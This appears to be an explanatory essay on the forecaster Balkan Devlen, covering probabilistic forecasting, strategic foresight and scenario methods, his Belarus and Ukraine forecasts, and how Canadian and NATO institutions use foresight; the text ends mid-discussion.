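# Balkan Devlen on strategic foresight and forecasting for Canadian and allied policy

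## Devlen's work and the difference between forecasting and foresight

Balkan Devlen is an international relations scholar in Ottawa. He writes about NATO, Russia and China, the geopolitics of artificial intelligence (AI), and how governments can prepare for an uncertain future. He argues that they should use probabilistic forecasting and strategic foresight together. Probabilistic forecasting estimates the numerical probability that a precisely defined event will happen by a stated date. Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures, which planners use to test their plans and assumptions.

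Devlen is a senior fellow at the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, an Ottawa think tank where he used to direct the Transatlantic Program, and Senior Fellow for Strategic Foresight at the Montreal Institute for Global Security. He is also an adjunct research professor at Carleton University, where he teaches the geopolitics of AI and transatlantic security, and a senior fellow at the Centre for Strategic Statecraft (2026), a think tank that opened in Vancouver on 8 September 2026 to connect Canadian foreign policy with economic security, technology and defence. He previously held faculty posts in the United States, Turkey and Denmark. According to the centre's biography, *Balkan Devlen*, Russia sanctioned him in April 2022 and Poland awarded him its Gold Cross of Merit in June 2025. Both facts are probably relevant when reading his work on Russia.

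Devlen also sells forecasting and foresight. He is a principal of Pendulum Geopolitical Advisory, an Ottawa consultancy he co-founded with Jonathan Berkshire Miller (ICDS, *Jonathan Berkshire Miller*). He offers clients forecasts, scenarios and briefings, and he works as a forecaster and trainer for Good Judgment, a company that grew out of a forecasting tournament. According to the NATO Association of Canada's *Dr. Balkan Devlen*, he has also advised and trained defence and intelligence agencies in NATO and the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), as well as banks, large companies and UN agencies. He therefore has a financial interest in the work he urges governments to do more of. He may still be right, and may know the work better than his critics because he does it for a living, but his testimony about its value needs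 support from people who don't profit from it.

Devlen has set out his views in podcast interviews and many short pieces, including papers and opinion articles for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute and the Canadian press. One example is a June 2020 column on foreign policy in The Hill Times, published after Canada lost its bid for a seat on the UN Security Council. He also wrote ten posts for his newsletter, *Hindsight 20/20*. Seven appeared between July and October 2020, including an essay called "Probabilistic Foresight", and three appeared in February 2022 on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. In August 2026 he contributed a short critique of Canada's AI strategy to *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, a policy forum by da Mota, Devlen and colleagues.

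### One question, three products

Suppose Canada's defence minister asks how far the brigade that Canada leads in Latvia can rely on American support over the next few years. (The numbers and futures that follow are invented.)

A forecaster cannot answer that question as it stands, because nobody could later tell whether the answer was right. The forecaster asks instead whether the United States will have fewer than 60,000 troops in Europe on 31 December 2027, by the Pentagon's count. The forecast is a probability, say 30%, which the forecaster revises as news comes in. Anyone can check it against the Pentagon's count on New Year's Day 2028.

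A foresight team would write three or four scenarios, each a coherent account of how the future could unfold. In one, the Americans stay but charge their allies more. In another, they leave over five years on a published timetable. In a third, they pull out within weeks because of a war in the Pacific. The team then tests the Canadian plan against each scenario, asking questions such as who supplies air defence and who moves the ammunition. If the plan fails in all three because the same transport aircraft are missing, the minister learns of that shortage without anyone having made a prediction. According to Common Dreams' *We Can't Prevent Future Nuclear Wars Unless We Imagine Them Today* (2021), this kind of exercise, which the oil company Shell made famous, is meant to stop planners from assuming that tomorrow will resemble today.

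Anticipatory intelligence is the work of looking for emerging developments and warning decision makers before they become crises. Here, analysts would watch for early signs that one of the futures had begun, such as a housing contract near an American base that nobody renews or a unit that goes home with no replacement. This work depends on the other two methods, since scenarios help analysts choose which signs to look for and a probability helps a minister decide whether to act on them.

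These are three of many such methods. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* also includes tabletop exercises, risk management and red teams (groups that attack a plan to find its faults), and notes that people know much less about how well such tools work. Forecasting is the exception because forecasts can be scored for accuracy.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a Canadian government will fall before 1 June and it does, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the government survives, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 has done worse than that.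 Because the difference is squared, confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A forecaster who said 95% and was wrong would score about 0.90.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. The forecaster who said 80% and saw the government survive may have judged well, since events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five. An employer would want to know the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen.

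That takes many forecasts to establish. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes ten independent forecasts at 70%, there is about a 15% chance that five or fewer of the events will happen, making the forecaster look overconfident. With a hundred such forecasts, there is almost no chance that fifty or fewer will happen. A skilled forecaster must also distinguish the cases where an event is likely from those where it is unlikely. If it rains on 30% of days in a city, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. A forecaster who can tell the wet days from the dry ones will get a lower, and therefore better, average Brier score.

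### The Good Judgment Project

Most of the case for forecasting as a government tool, and Devlen's own credentials in the field, come from one experiment. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, opened a tournament among five research teams. Over four years the organisers posed about 500 questions, such as "Will the euro fall below $1.20 in the next year?" The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

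In *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, Paal describes how the researchers worked. They recruited 3,365 volunteers, who entered probabilities on a website, argued in its comments section and updated their numbers when they liked. The volunteers received training material that took about an hour to read and covered calibration, common biases, and base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened in the past. The researchers put people in teams and tracked everyone's scores. They named the top 2% superforecasters and grouped them together.

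Finally, an algorithm combined the individual forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records and to those who updated often, and then "extremized" the result by pushing it away from 50%. The reasoning is that if five people each say 70% based on different evidence, someone with all the evidence should be surer than any of them. A standard formula replaces the average p with pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where a is greater than 1. With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%.

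The project reported that its best forecasts were 35% to 72% more accurate than those of the four rival teams. According to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, it reached the accuracy IARPA required for the final year by the end of the first year, and IARPA then stopped working with the other teams. Eva Chen, a researcher on one of the losing teams who later became Good Judgment's chief scientist, told the magazine that her old team had focused on clever algorithms and the winners on people.

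In a master class that Edge (2015) transcribed, Tetlock named four factors behind his success: good recruits, interaction in teams, training and the extremizing algorithm. He said his reputation had attracted better volunteers than his rivals had, but that this was not the biggest factor. Paal gives the most weight to selection, which here means picking out the best forecasters once their scores are known. Superforecasters scored 30% to 40% better than the whole pool. The difference between recruitment and selection matters for a government, which can't easily acquire Tetlock's reputation but could score its own staff's forecasts.

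Independent work supports the central finding, that a small group of people forecast much better than everyone else, but casts some doubt on the rest. From 2017 the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment ran a three-year tournament with 1,375 participants and 240 questions. Participants forecast 521 days ahead on average, about four times as far as in the American tournament, and could not revise an answer after the first week. The top group scored −0.36 on a standardised Brier scale, almost the same as the −0.37 of the American superforecasters' first answers. But the Norwegian group had no training and did not work in teams, so the result does not support the claim that training and teams improve accuracy. Konstantinos Nikolopoulos of Durham University Business School ran a smaller test, with 314 people over nine months, and found two superforecasters. He told Popular Science that any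 organisation could hold such a contest among its own employees.

### The comparison with intelligence analysts

In its most famous result, the project reported that its best forecasts beat a prediction market of US intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 34%. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Popular retellings have exaggerated this result. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes* says the project's methods beat "thousands of people in the intelligence services with access to classified information", which sounds as if amateurs reading newspapers had reasoned better than the analysts.

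The experiment cannot show that, because the two sides differed in more than their members. It compared a market price with the output of an algorithm that its designers had tuned to favour the best people in a large pool and to sharpen their joint answer. Some of the 34% is due to the algorithm, but the figure doesn't show how much. A market with few active traders would also produce poor prices, however much the traders knew. But Tetlock told the Edge class that teams and prediction markets performed about equally for the most part in his own tournament, so the market format alone may not explain the gap. The superforecasters were also the top 2% of their pool, and nobody had selected the analysts in the same way. A fairer contest would take the best 2% of analysts, train them, put them in teams and apply the same algorithm.

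The Norwegian tournament offers a little fairer comparison, since defence researchers with classified access answered the same questions in the same format as other participants. The superforecasters beat them too, by a margin that Paal calls strikingly similar to the American one. But this still compares a selected group with an unselected one. The results support a more modest claim, that access to secrets does not by itself make a person good at estimating probabilities, and that people who are good at it can be identified by scoring their forecasts.

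Devlen was one of the people identified through these scores. On 19 February 2021, he discussed how he came to quantified forecasting on *GGWP 1 w/ Dr. Balkan Devlen*, the first episode of Global Guessing's weekly podcast, hosted by Clay Graubard and Andrew Eaddy. The hosts' published summary lists his path to becoming a superforecaster, how social science theory can inform predictions, and why forecasting has so little presence in universities, but it doesn't include his answers. The episode's title includes the word "incentives" without specifying whose. Tetlock's earlier research suggests one deterrent, though Devlen may have given a different explanation. Seasoned political experts in that study struggled to beat random guesses and tended to be overconfident, so a scholar with a reputation to protect has little to gain from a public score.

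Technology has also moved on since the project. IARPA followed it with a programme, REASON, that uses AI to make instant suggestions to analysts. Dan Schwarz, who runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch and so also has a product to sell, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI is "at least competitive with humans and even teams of humans".

### Where forecasting runs out

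Even an excellent forecaster needs a question with a date and a clear test, and policy makers often care about things that have neither. Steven Rieber, who managed the tournament for IARPA, told Popular Science that nobody can score a prediction in a US threat assessment that "friction" over Taiwan would grow, though it means something to readers. Good Judgment's answer is to write several narrow questions around the vague one and let the client draw conclusions from the combined forecasts. That helps, but somebody still has to decide which narrow questions represent the larger one, and a forecast can't be used to make that choice.

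Tetlock calls this the trade-off between rigour and relevance. It gets worse over longer horizons. The tournament's questions typically resolved within about 100 days, while in his earlier study expert judgments on events more than five years away were close to random guessing. A government buying submarines or deciding where to base a brigade has to think well beyond five years.

Forecasting does not have to rely on predictable environments and stable assumptions, since a superforecaster can revise a probability from 30% to 55% in a week. Some writers conclude that foresight should replace forecasting. A 2026 article from McMaster University's DeGroote School of Business, *Strategic Management*, describes a shift "from forecasting to foresight" as old planning assumptions fail, but it refers only to forecasting that depends on stable conditions. One weakness of scenarios is that a vivid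 story with no probability attached can take up as much of a minister's attention as a likely one.

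## How Devlen combines scenarios with probabilities

Devlen proposes using the two methods together, a combination he called "probabilistic foresight" in a newsletter essay of that name on 13 October 2020. In its summary line, he offers "80% of the benefits with 20% of the…". The newsletter's archive cuts the line off there, so the saving could be in effort, cost or time.

Whichever he meant, he is making one claim about feasibility and another about the resources required. The second is hard to check. To know that a version requiring fewer resources keeps 80% of the benefit, someone would have to measure the full benefit, and fp21 notes that there is much less evidence for scenarios than for forecasting, so the 80/20 split is best read as a rule of thumb.

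Some practitioners share the instinct behind it. In *Strategic Foresight*, a post on the OECD website, Polchar and Jonason compare foresight specialists to dentists who only talk about surgery. They argue that governments would gain more from small, frequent exercises, the equivalent of brushing their teeth. This is a professional opinion, not a measurement, but a ministry that spends an afternoon on scenarios every quarter will at least have recent scenarios to work from.

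### Scoblic and Tetlock's question clusters

*Foreign Affairs* published Scoblic and Tetlock's *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) on the day Devlen's essay came out. The article proposes the same combination and explains how to carry it out. In their account, scenario planners believe there are too many possible futures for anyone to call one more than plausible, while forecasters believe they can calculate the odds. Scoblic and Tetlock think each camp correctly identifies the other's weakness.

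Their example is China. In 2020 RAND, an American research organisation, described four versions of China in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Such a wide range of outcomes is little help to a planner deciding which ships to buy. Forecasters face the trade-off between rigour and relevance. They can estimate the chance that a clash in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by 31 December, but not how far China will threaten American interests over decades, because even a clairvoyant would need "threaten" and "interests" defined before answering.

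Scoblic and Tetlock therefore connect the two with short-term questions. After writing their scenarios, planners choose a cluster of precise questions whose answers should differ depending on which scenario is unfolding. Forecasters give each question a probability and update it over time. If the probabilities across the cluster shift towards one scenario, the planners reconsider their strategy. As questions resolve, they revise the scenarios and write new ones. For a scenario in which China triumphs, the cluster might include whether Beijing will control the Taiwan-held island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020 and whether Chinese growth will exceed 10% in 2023.

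If the forecast for the island rose from 10% to 20%, Scoblic and Tetlock say, the US Navy should take notice at once, but the change need not settle the debate about 2050. Bayes' rule shows how little such a change can affect the probability of a long-term scenario. In an invented example, a planner gives the triumphant scenario a 20% chance, and thinks China would seize the island with 30% probability in that scenario and 5% in the others. The overall chance of a seizure is then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 10%. A seizure would raise the probability of the triumphant scenario to 0.06 / 0.10 = 60%, and the absence of one would lower it to about 16%. If forecasters now double the chance of a seizure to 20%, the scenario's probability rises only to 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 16%, or roughly 24%.

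The method has advantages over the warning lists that American intelligence has kept since the early 1960s, which name events that might precede an attack, such as large troop manoeuvres. An analyst with such a list waits for the event, whereas analysts can revise a forecast before it happens. Exact wording also makes it harder for an analyst who expects a war to see signs of it everywhere. Assigning probabilities helps prevent a common error in judging stories. People may rate a war with China that starts in the Taiwan Strait as more likely than a war with China from any cause, even though the second includes the first and so must be at least as likely.

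But someone has to estimate the 30% and the 5% in the example above, and those figures are much harder to score than the forecast about the island. No one will know until 2050 whether the island was a good sign of a triumphant China. By Scoblic and Tetlock's account, even the best forecasters lose their advantage three to five years out, so a cluster of questions can't make a 30-year scenario scorable. It can only show planners that the next year looks more like the start of one scenario than of another. Choosing good questions is hard too. China's economy last grew by more than 10% in 2010, so forecasters in 2020 would have put the chance of such growth in 2023 close to zero whichever future they expected, and planners would have learned almost nothing from the forecast.

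Others have tried similar methods. *Future Indices*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes Foretell, a pilot project that tried to connect big scenarios to near-term crowd forecasts. RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus later produced a fuller procedure, which Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman describe in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. They break each scenario into drivers, subdrivers and observable signals. They turn the signals into questions, keep those whose answers would be most informative, and feed the forecasts back into the scenarios in time for the client's planning cycle. This may be the right way to do it, but it takes considerable effort, since the five steps need project managers, subject experts, forecasters and the officials who will use the results.

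### The four fates of Lukashenko

Devlen had already taken a similar approach to Belarus. On 9 August 2020 Alexander Lukashenko, its ruler since 1994, claimed victory in an election that much of the country thought he had stolen, and huge protests followed. Eight days later Devlen published "The Four Fates of Lukashenko: Lukashescu, Lukanovych, Lukassad, or Lukaduro?"

Each name stands for a scenario. Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in 1989 and soldiers shot him. Ukraine's Viktor Yanukovych fled to Russia in 2014. Syria's Bashar al-Assad fought a civil war and survived with the help of Russian forces, and Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro outlasted protests and sanctions because his security services stayed loyal. A reader who knows the four men can remember all four scenarios and what to watch for in each: whether the army turns on the leader, whether he tries to flee, whether Russia intervenes,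 or whether the riot police stay loyal.

Lukashenko stayed in power, and of the four fates Devlen set out for him, "Lukaduro" fits best. Gabuev and Shraibman (2024), of the Carnegie Endowment, describe 2020 as the point of no return in his balancing act between Russia and the West, and describe him as desperate for support. He was still in charge in October 2024, when the Dutch institute Clingendael held a workshop on the future of Belarus. The institute's *Domestic political factors* reports that the experts there gave great weight to the regime's capacity for repression and the cohesion of its elite, and much less to the opposition.

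The set contained roughly the right answer. That deserves some credit, but the title and subtitle give no probabilities for the outcomes they list, and those outcomes, which range from execution to survival, cover most of the possibilities for a dictator. Scoring the list would require a probability for each fate, a date, and a rule for telling the fates apart. "Lukassad" and "Lukaduro" both describe a ruler who survives, and either could fit Lukashenko, who had both Russian support and loyal police. The meaning of a label can also change. "Lukassad" refers to a ruler whom Russia saves, but Assad fled to Moscow in December 2024 and so ended up like Yanukovych.

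The names also leave out a handover to a successor, which was a serious possibility. Carleton University's *2021 Belarus Conflict Diagnostic* (2021) considered it more likely that the regime would repress the protests and that a pro-Russian successor would "ultimately" replace Lukashenko. The regime did repress the protests, but more than three years later no successor had replaced him. The prediction is hard to prove wrong because "ultimately" sets no deadline. *Four Scenarios for the Crisis in Belarus* (2020), from the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), did set a horizon of one year. In one of its scenarios, "Frozen Belarus", the regime survived with Russian help and without a bloody crackdown.

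A forecaster can guard against omissions by adding a fifth category for all other outcomes and giving it a probability. If that probability is as high as 30%, the scenarios are missing something important. Few commentators revisit their predictions in public before the outcome is known, but Devlen returned to his Belarus forecast twice, on 15 September and 29 October 2020, the second time alongside an update on the American election.

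### Ukraine, February 2022

Devlen does give probabilities in his Ukraine posts. On 6 February 2022, with Russian troops massed on the border, he put the chance of military action at 70% and of "a proper ground invasion" at 50/50.

If every ground invasion counts as military action, the two figures imply a 50% chance of invasion, a 20% chance (70 − 50) of lesser action such as air strikes or a limited push, and a 30% chance of no action. They also imply that if Russia acted at all, the chance of a full invasion was 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%. So Devlen thought that Putin, if he acted, would probably not stop at a small operation, which the scenarios alone would not have shown.

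The headline could also mean that there is a 50/50 chance of an invasion if Russia acts. The overall chance of invasion would then be 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%, which is a very different warning. The numbers expose this ambiguity, which "likely" and "quite possible" would have hidden, and a minister's aide could have cleared it up with one phone call. They are useful in this way even if they are falsely precise, as critics of numerical forecasts often complain. It is fair to doubt that anyone can tell a 70% chance of war from a 75% chance.

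On 12 February Devlen raised his estimate to 75% for military action involving ground troops before 1 April. He included the case where Russia "officially" moved soldiers into the part of Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, that it already controlled through proxies. This event is broader than a proper invasion and narrower than military action of any kind. Assuming the same deadline, his earlier figures imply a probability between 50% and 70% for it, so his real increase was between 5 and 25 points, while the headline figures show an increase of only 5.

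In his post of 18 February, Devlen thought it increasingly likely that things would start in Donbas, and asked whether they would end there. He wrote that whatever was coming would come within a couple of weeks at most. He gave no number in the headline or the opening lines, but he was soon proved right. On 21 February Russia recognised the two breakaway republics in Donbas, and Russian columns crossed the border as "peacekeepers", according to Barbashin's *Putin in the Donbass*. This was enough to make the forecast of 12 February correct, and it would have been just as correct if Putin had stopped there.

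He did not stop, and on 24 February Russian tanks entered along three main axes, from Belarus in the north, into Donbas in the east and from Crimea in the south, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Devlen was right that the crisis would begin in Donbas, but the full invasion did not spread outwards from there.

The day before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Devlen set out three scenarios in a National Post column that the Macdonald-Laurier Institute republished. In the first, Russia would seize the roughly 60% of Donbas that Ukraine still held and go no further. In the second, it would keep to the existing front line, an option he called Putin's off-ramp. In the third, which is what happened, it would invent a pretext and invade well beyond Donbas to force Kyiv to capitulate.

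He gave the scenarios no probabilities, and they overlap, since he warned that the first carried a significant risk of turning into the third. His figures from 6 February could have helped. Now that Russian troops had moved, the nested reading of those figures made a full invasion about 71% likely, or somewhat less if a bloodless entry into friendly territory hinted at the off-ramp. Readers would have learned more from "around two in three" than from his statement that "we are not out of the woods". But he recommended more weapons for Ukraine, harsher sanctions and a united NATO whichever scenario came true. The odds matter less when the same measures make sense in every case, though they would have mattered a great deal to someone deciding whether to evacuate an embassy that night.

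A question on Good Judgment Open, the company's public forecasting site, had already divided the possibilities better. The user Nick-Nolan (2021) asked whether NATO or one of its members would accuse Russian forces of invading Ukraine by 31 May 2022. Forecasters had to divide 100% among four answers: only in the two Donbas regions, only elsewhere, both there and elsewhere, or not at all. These answers cover every possibility without overlapping. The question closed with "both" as the correct answer.

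### Scores, and the comparison with Metaculus

Because the events happened, each forecast's Brier score is the square of the difference between its probability and 100%. Devlen's 70% for military action scores 0.09, his 50% for invasion scores 0.25, and his 75% for ground troops scores about 0.06. His headline could also be read, less naturally, as giving invasion a 35% probability, which would score 0.42.

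The natural comparison for Devlen's forecast is the crowd forecast on Metaculus, where more than a thousand people answered *Will Russia invade Ukrainian territory before 2023?* (2021). Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Ukraine Warcasting* puts the crowd forecast at 44% on 31 January and 49% on 2 February, close to Devlen's 50% a few days later. According to Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022), it then rose to 65% on 12 February, 75% on 19 February and 89% on 22 February.

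Another account from Metaculus does not quite match. Around 17 or 18 February, the company's Dempsey reported 65% as the "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to forecasters with good records, and 79% as the community median. A 65% Metaculus forecast could therefore be the ordinary crowd forecast on 12 February or the weighted forecast almost a week later. Both may be accurate, because the forecasts were changing quickly, but anyone comparing them with Devlen's has to specify which one they mean.

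| Date in 2022 | Forecaster | Event | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Metaculus crowd | Invasion before 2023 | 49% | 0.26 |
| 6 February | Devlen | Military action | 70% | 0.09 |
| 6 February | Devlen | Proper ground invasion | 50% | 0.25 |
| 12 February | Devlen | Action with ground troops before 1 April | 75% | 0.06 |
| 12 February | Metaculus crowd | Invasion before 2023 | 65% | 0.12 |
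| About 18 February | Metaculus, weighted | Invasion before 2023 | 65% | 0.12 |
| About 18 February | Metaculus, median | Invasion before 2023 | 79% | 0.04 |
| 22 February | Metaculus crowd | Invasion before 2023 | 89% | 0.01 |

Devlen's 12 February forecast looks better than the Metaculus crowd's by 0.06 to 0.12, but the two were forecasting different things. The Metaculus question ran until the end of the year, which should raise the probability. Dempsey describes it as a question about new territory, so an official Russian move into Russian-held Donbas, which Devlen counted, would presumably not have qualified, and that should lower the probability. The size of these effects is unknown. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* used a third definition, which required at least 50,000 Russian troops but did count the separatist areas. If 10,000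 soldiers had entered Donetsk under the Russian flag, that would have met Devlen's definition but not RAND's.

Timing also affects the comparison. The Metaculus question opened on 11 December 2021, and the crowd's forecast was 35% the next day. Although the crowd forecast well in the final fortnight, its baseline score for the whole period was −6.1, on a scale where a constant 50% earns zero. Devlen's newsletter forecasts began only 18 days before the invasion, when the evidence was much stronger, so his average includes no low early forecasts.

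### Why one war can't establish skill

Suppose an employer has no idea which of two forecasters is better. One gives an event a 75% chance, the other gives it 65%, and it happens. The first forecaster's probability was about 1.15 times the second's (0.75 / 0.65), so the employer's confidence that the first is better should rise from 50% to 54%. If they kept disagreeing by that much, and the first forecaster's probabilities were always exactly right, it would take about 130 independent questions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the first forecaster's favour. Devlen's February forecasts don't count as several independent questions, because they all depended on a single decision by one man.

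Other people's records from the same month show that one correct forecast can easily mislead readers about a forecaster's other judgments. According to Astral Codex Ten, the writer Richard Hanania gave an invasion a 65% chance on 2 February and 95% just before it began, a better record on that question than Devlen's. But Hanania also expected far less Ukrainian resistance than Russia met. The military theorist Edward Luttwak correctly predicted that Russia would struggle to conquer Ukraine, but wrongly concluded from this that Putin would not try.

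Devlen's Ukraine forecasts were sensible, public and at least as good as the crowd's, and he made them when many commentators were dismissing American warnings. They are consistent with the skill that earned him the superforecaster label, but the evidence for that skill is his tournament record. His teaching reflects the same caution. He coordinated *Forecasting in International Relations*, a University of Copenhagen course in which students spent a semester forecasting live questions on Good Judgment Open and read Nassim Taleb on the limits of statistics. They received detailed feedback on their performance but were assessed on the quality of their participation, not on whether their predictions came true.

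## How foresight can reach decisions in Canada and NATO

Devlen published his February 2022 forecasts in a newsletter that officials were not obliged to read. In September he had a more direct route to a decision, through a parliamentary committee that was examining an exemption from Canada's sanctions. The exemption allowed turbines for Nord Stream 1, a pipeline carrying Russian gas to Germany, to be repaired in Montreal. The committee met on 7 September (House of Commons Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs and International Development, *Evidence*, 2022).

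In remarks published by the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, Devlen told the members that Moscow had cut off the gas for political reasons. He therefore expected the exemption to have no effect on whether the gas flowed again. He also expected no European backlash if Canada ended it, and he gave no probabilities for these forecasts. He argued that keeping the exemption would help the Kremlin divide the allies and show other countries that the West broke its own sanctions when they hurt. He recommended revoking the permit and shipping Canadian liquefied natural gas to Europe as fast as possible.

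On 26 September explosions wrecked most of the Nord Stream system, so it was impossible to find out whether the turbines would have mattered. The government revoked the exemption in December. Ukraine and several other critics had also demanded this, so it is unclear how much Devlen influenced the decision. His advice on gas could not have helped that winter because, as he pointed out the following March, Canada had no export terminal on its east coast.

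Still, this case had a much clearer route to a decision than most official work on the future. A committee asked a question, an outside expert answered it in public, and ministers had a single permit to keep or cancel. The only missing step was scoring the expert's answer afterward, which parliamentary committees don't do.

### Who does the work

Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight centre, reports through the deputy minister of Employment and Social Development Canada to the employment minister, according to its *About Us* page. A steering committee of senior officials and a few outsiders directs it. One co-chair comes from the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. Global Affairs Canada and the electronic spy agency have seats, but National Defence is not listed, so a question about the brigade in Latvia would probably have to reach Policy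 Horizons some other way. The list may be out of date, since the page gives the minister a title that the government dropped in 2023.

Policy Horizons does not publish commentary on government decisions. Outsiders can read its scenarios but can't easily find out what ministers did with them. Its budget may also come under pressure. It is a small unit within Employment and Social Development Canada, which plans to cut spending by $156.8 million in 2026–27 and by $780.5 million in 2028–29, along with about 1,500 full-time positions. These totals don't show how the cuts will affect Policy Horizons.

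Global Affairs Canada has had a foreign policy research and foresight division, and National Defence has studied future wars to decide what forces to build. Intelligence assessment is separate from this work. The Intelligence Assessment Secretariat in the Privy Council Office writes for the prime minister, cabinet and senior officials, while the military and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service have their own analysts. In their *Introduction for Intelligence Analysis and Policy Making*, Thomas Juneau and Stephanie Carvin point out that analysis gets far less money and staff than collection and operations, although senior policy makers mostly see analytical products.

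NATO has a more formal route. Allied Command Transformation, a NATO headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, produces a Strategic Foresight Analysis, whose 2023 edition looked about 20 years ahead. Planners draw on such work when they estimate what operations the alliance may face and what forces it would need. NATO then divides the required forces among its members as capability targets, and no ally can veto its own targets. Staff later review whether each country is meeting its targets, for example whether Canada has bought the air defence it promised, but the review is not designed to assess the quality of the foresight behind them.

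### What the critics want changed

The Privy Council Office published Canada's new national security strategy, *The Plan for a Stronger Canada* (2026), on 29 October 2026. It was the first in more than 20 years, according to Rigby (2026) in *What's in Canada's New National Security Plan?*. Trinh (2026) reports in *New national security strategy calls for worst-case scenario preparations including 'war'* that it calls for the country to prepare for every kind of emergency.

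CFJC Today's *Shifting global picture disrupted Canada’s national security strategy update* (2025) describes a memo in which John Hannaford, then the country's top civil servant, told Prime Minister Mark Carney that many of the assumptions behind an earlier draft of the strategy were "no longer valid". Strategic foresight is meant to catch this kind of problem. A team that had tested the draft against a future with an unfriendly US government would have known in advance which chapters depended on American goodwill. Some team may have done this, and the drafters may have taken the risk anyway. The memo is evidence that the plan was fragile, but only weak evidence of why.

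Several critics blame how the government organises its work. A 2022 University of Ottawa report called for a cabinet-level security body under the prime minister and a strong central assessment function serving the national security and intelligence adviser. Justin Trudeau created such a body, the National Security Council, in 2023. Policy Options' *Canada needs a better national security policy* (2021) had already called for firmer coordination of medium- and long-term policy. *Prepared*, a report from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, says the system has steadily improved but is too loosely integrated. It also recommends that the government regularly publish its assessment of the security environment, which would make the assessment easier to check later.

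A newer complaint is that Canada depends too much on its allies' intelligence assessments. Policy Options' *Canada needs an independent intelligence assessment agency* (2026) argues for relying less on them, and Greenspon (2026), in *Carney's Quiet Push to Diversify Canada's Intelligence Ties*, says Ottawa is rethinking how far it can trust Washington's. Because of the brigade in Latvia, Canada needs to know whether American troops will stay in Europe. American analysts are a poor source to rely on for that question, however good they are on Russia.

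CSIS is due to get more money, but not necessarily for analysis. Global News' *Canada’s $6B CSIS boost fuels speculation over foreign intelligence plans* reports that experts expect the government to consider a foreign spying branch like Britain's MI6. Such a branch would collect more secrets, but the Good Judgment results suggest that secrets alone don't improve forecasts.

An agency at arm's length from ministers can deliver unwelcome judgments more safely, but ministers can also ignore it more easily. The independence some critics want therefore conflicts with the closer link to decisions that others want, and a new agency would need some rule that obliges departments to respond to its work.

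Devlen does not seem to have joined this debate. The Macdonald-Laurier Institute lists his work from autumn 2020 to spring 2023, and none of the titles is about a government foresight unit. The closest is an article from the weeks before the 2020 American election, in which he urged Canada to practise foresight by making contingency plans for every outcome but did not assess the people who already do such work.

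### Should anyone keep score?

Forecasters also complain that governments rarely check how accurate their predictions were. Canada has at least one good counterexample. In 2014 David Mandel, a defence scientist, and Alan Barnes, a former intelligence official, published a study of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The forecasts were well calibrated and, if anything, slightly too cautious. The study shows that Canadian analysts' forecasts can be scored, but one study of one group's work is far from a routine in which every unit learns its own record.

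Foresight specialists can reasonably reply that their work is meant to widen the range of futures officials consider, and that it can't be judged by accuracy because it makes no predictions. Policy Horizons describes its purpose as giving the government a "future-oriented mindset and outlook". In 2024 it published a list of 35 possible disruptions that included a civil war in the United States. The list would not be wrong if that war never happened, and it would still have helped an official who read it and asked which Canadian supply chains run through Ohio.

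This reply is right that accuracy is the wrong test for a set of scenarios, but it is too generous to the people who commission them, because scenarios can be tested in other ways. One test is whether the set included anything like what happened. Another is whether a department changed a plan, a budget line or even a question because of the exercise. A third is whether anyone wrote down the assumptions, so that a later reader could see which one failed. A foresight unit that fails all three tests over ten years hasn't widened anyone's thinking in a way that matters. Where a foresight report does rate how likely something is, accuracy is a fair test, and somebody should turn the rating into a probability and a date.

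### Four models for using forecasts

Policymakers can also disregard accurate forecasts. In *Forecasting in Policymaking*, an article for fp21, Spokojny (2022) cites research showing that American officials essentially ignored the forecasts from the intelligence tournament and a similar project. He proposes four ways to connect forecasts with policy but admits that nobody yet knows which of them work.

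In the analytical model, officials receive a wide range of forecasts but otherwise work as before, which keeps costs and disruption low. Spokojny doubts that this changes much, because officials can pick out the forecasts that support what they already think. In the early warning model, forecasters watch for one danger, such as mass killings or pandemics. A foreign ministry could set up such a team inside the relevant bureau, but the officials who must act on its warnings would still have played no part in producing them.

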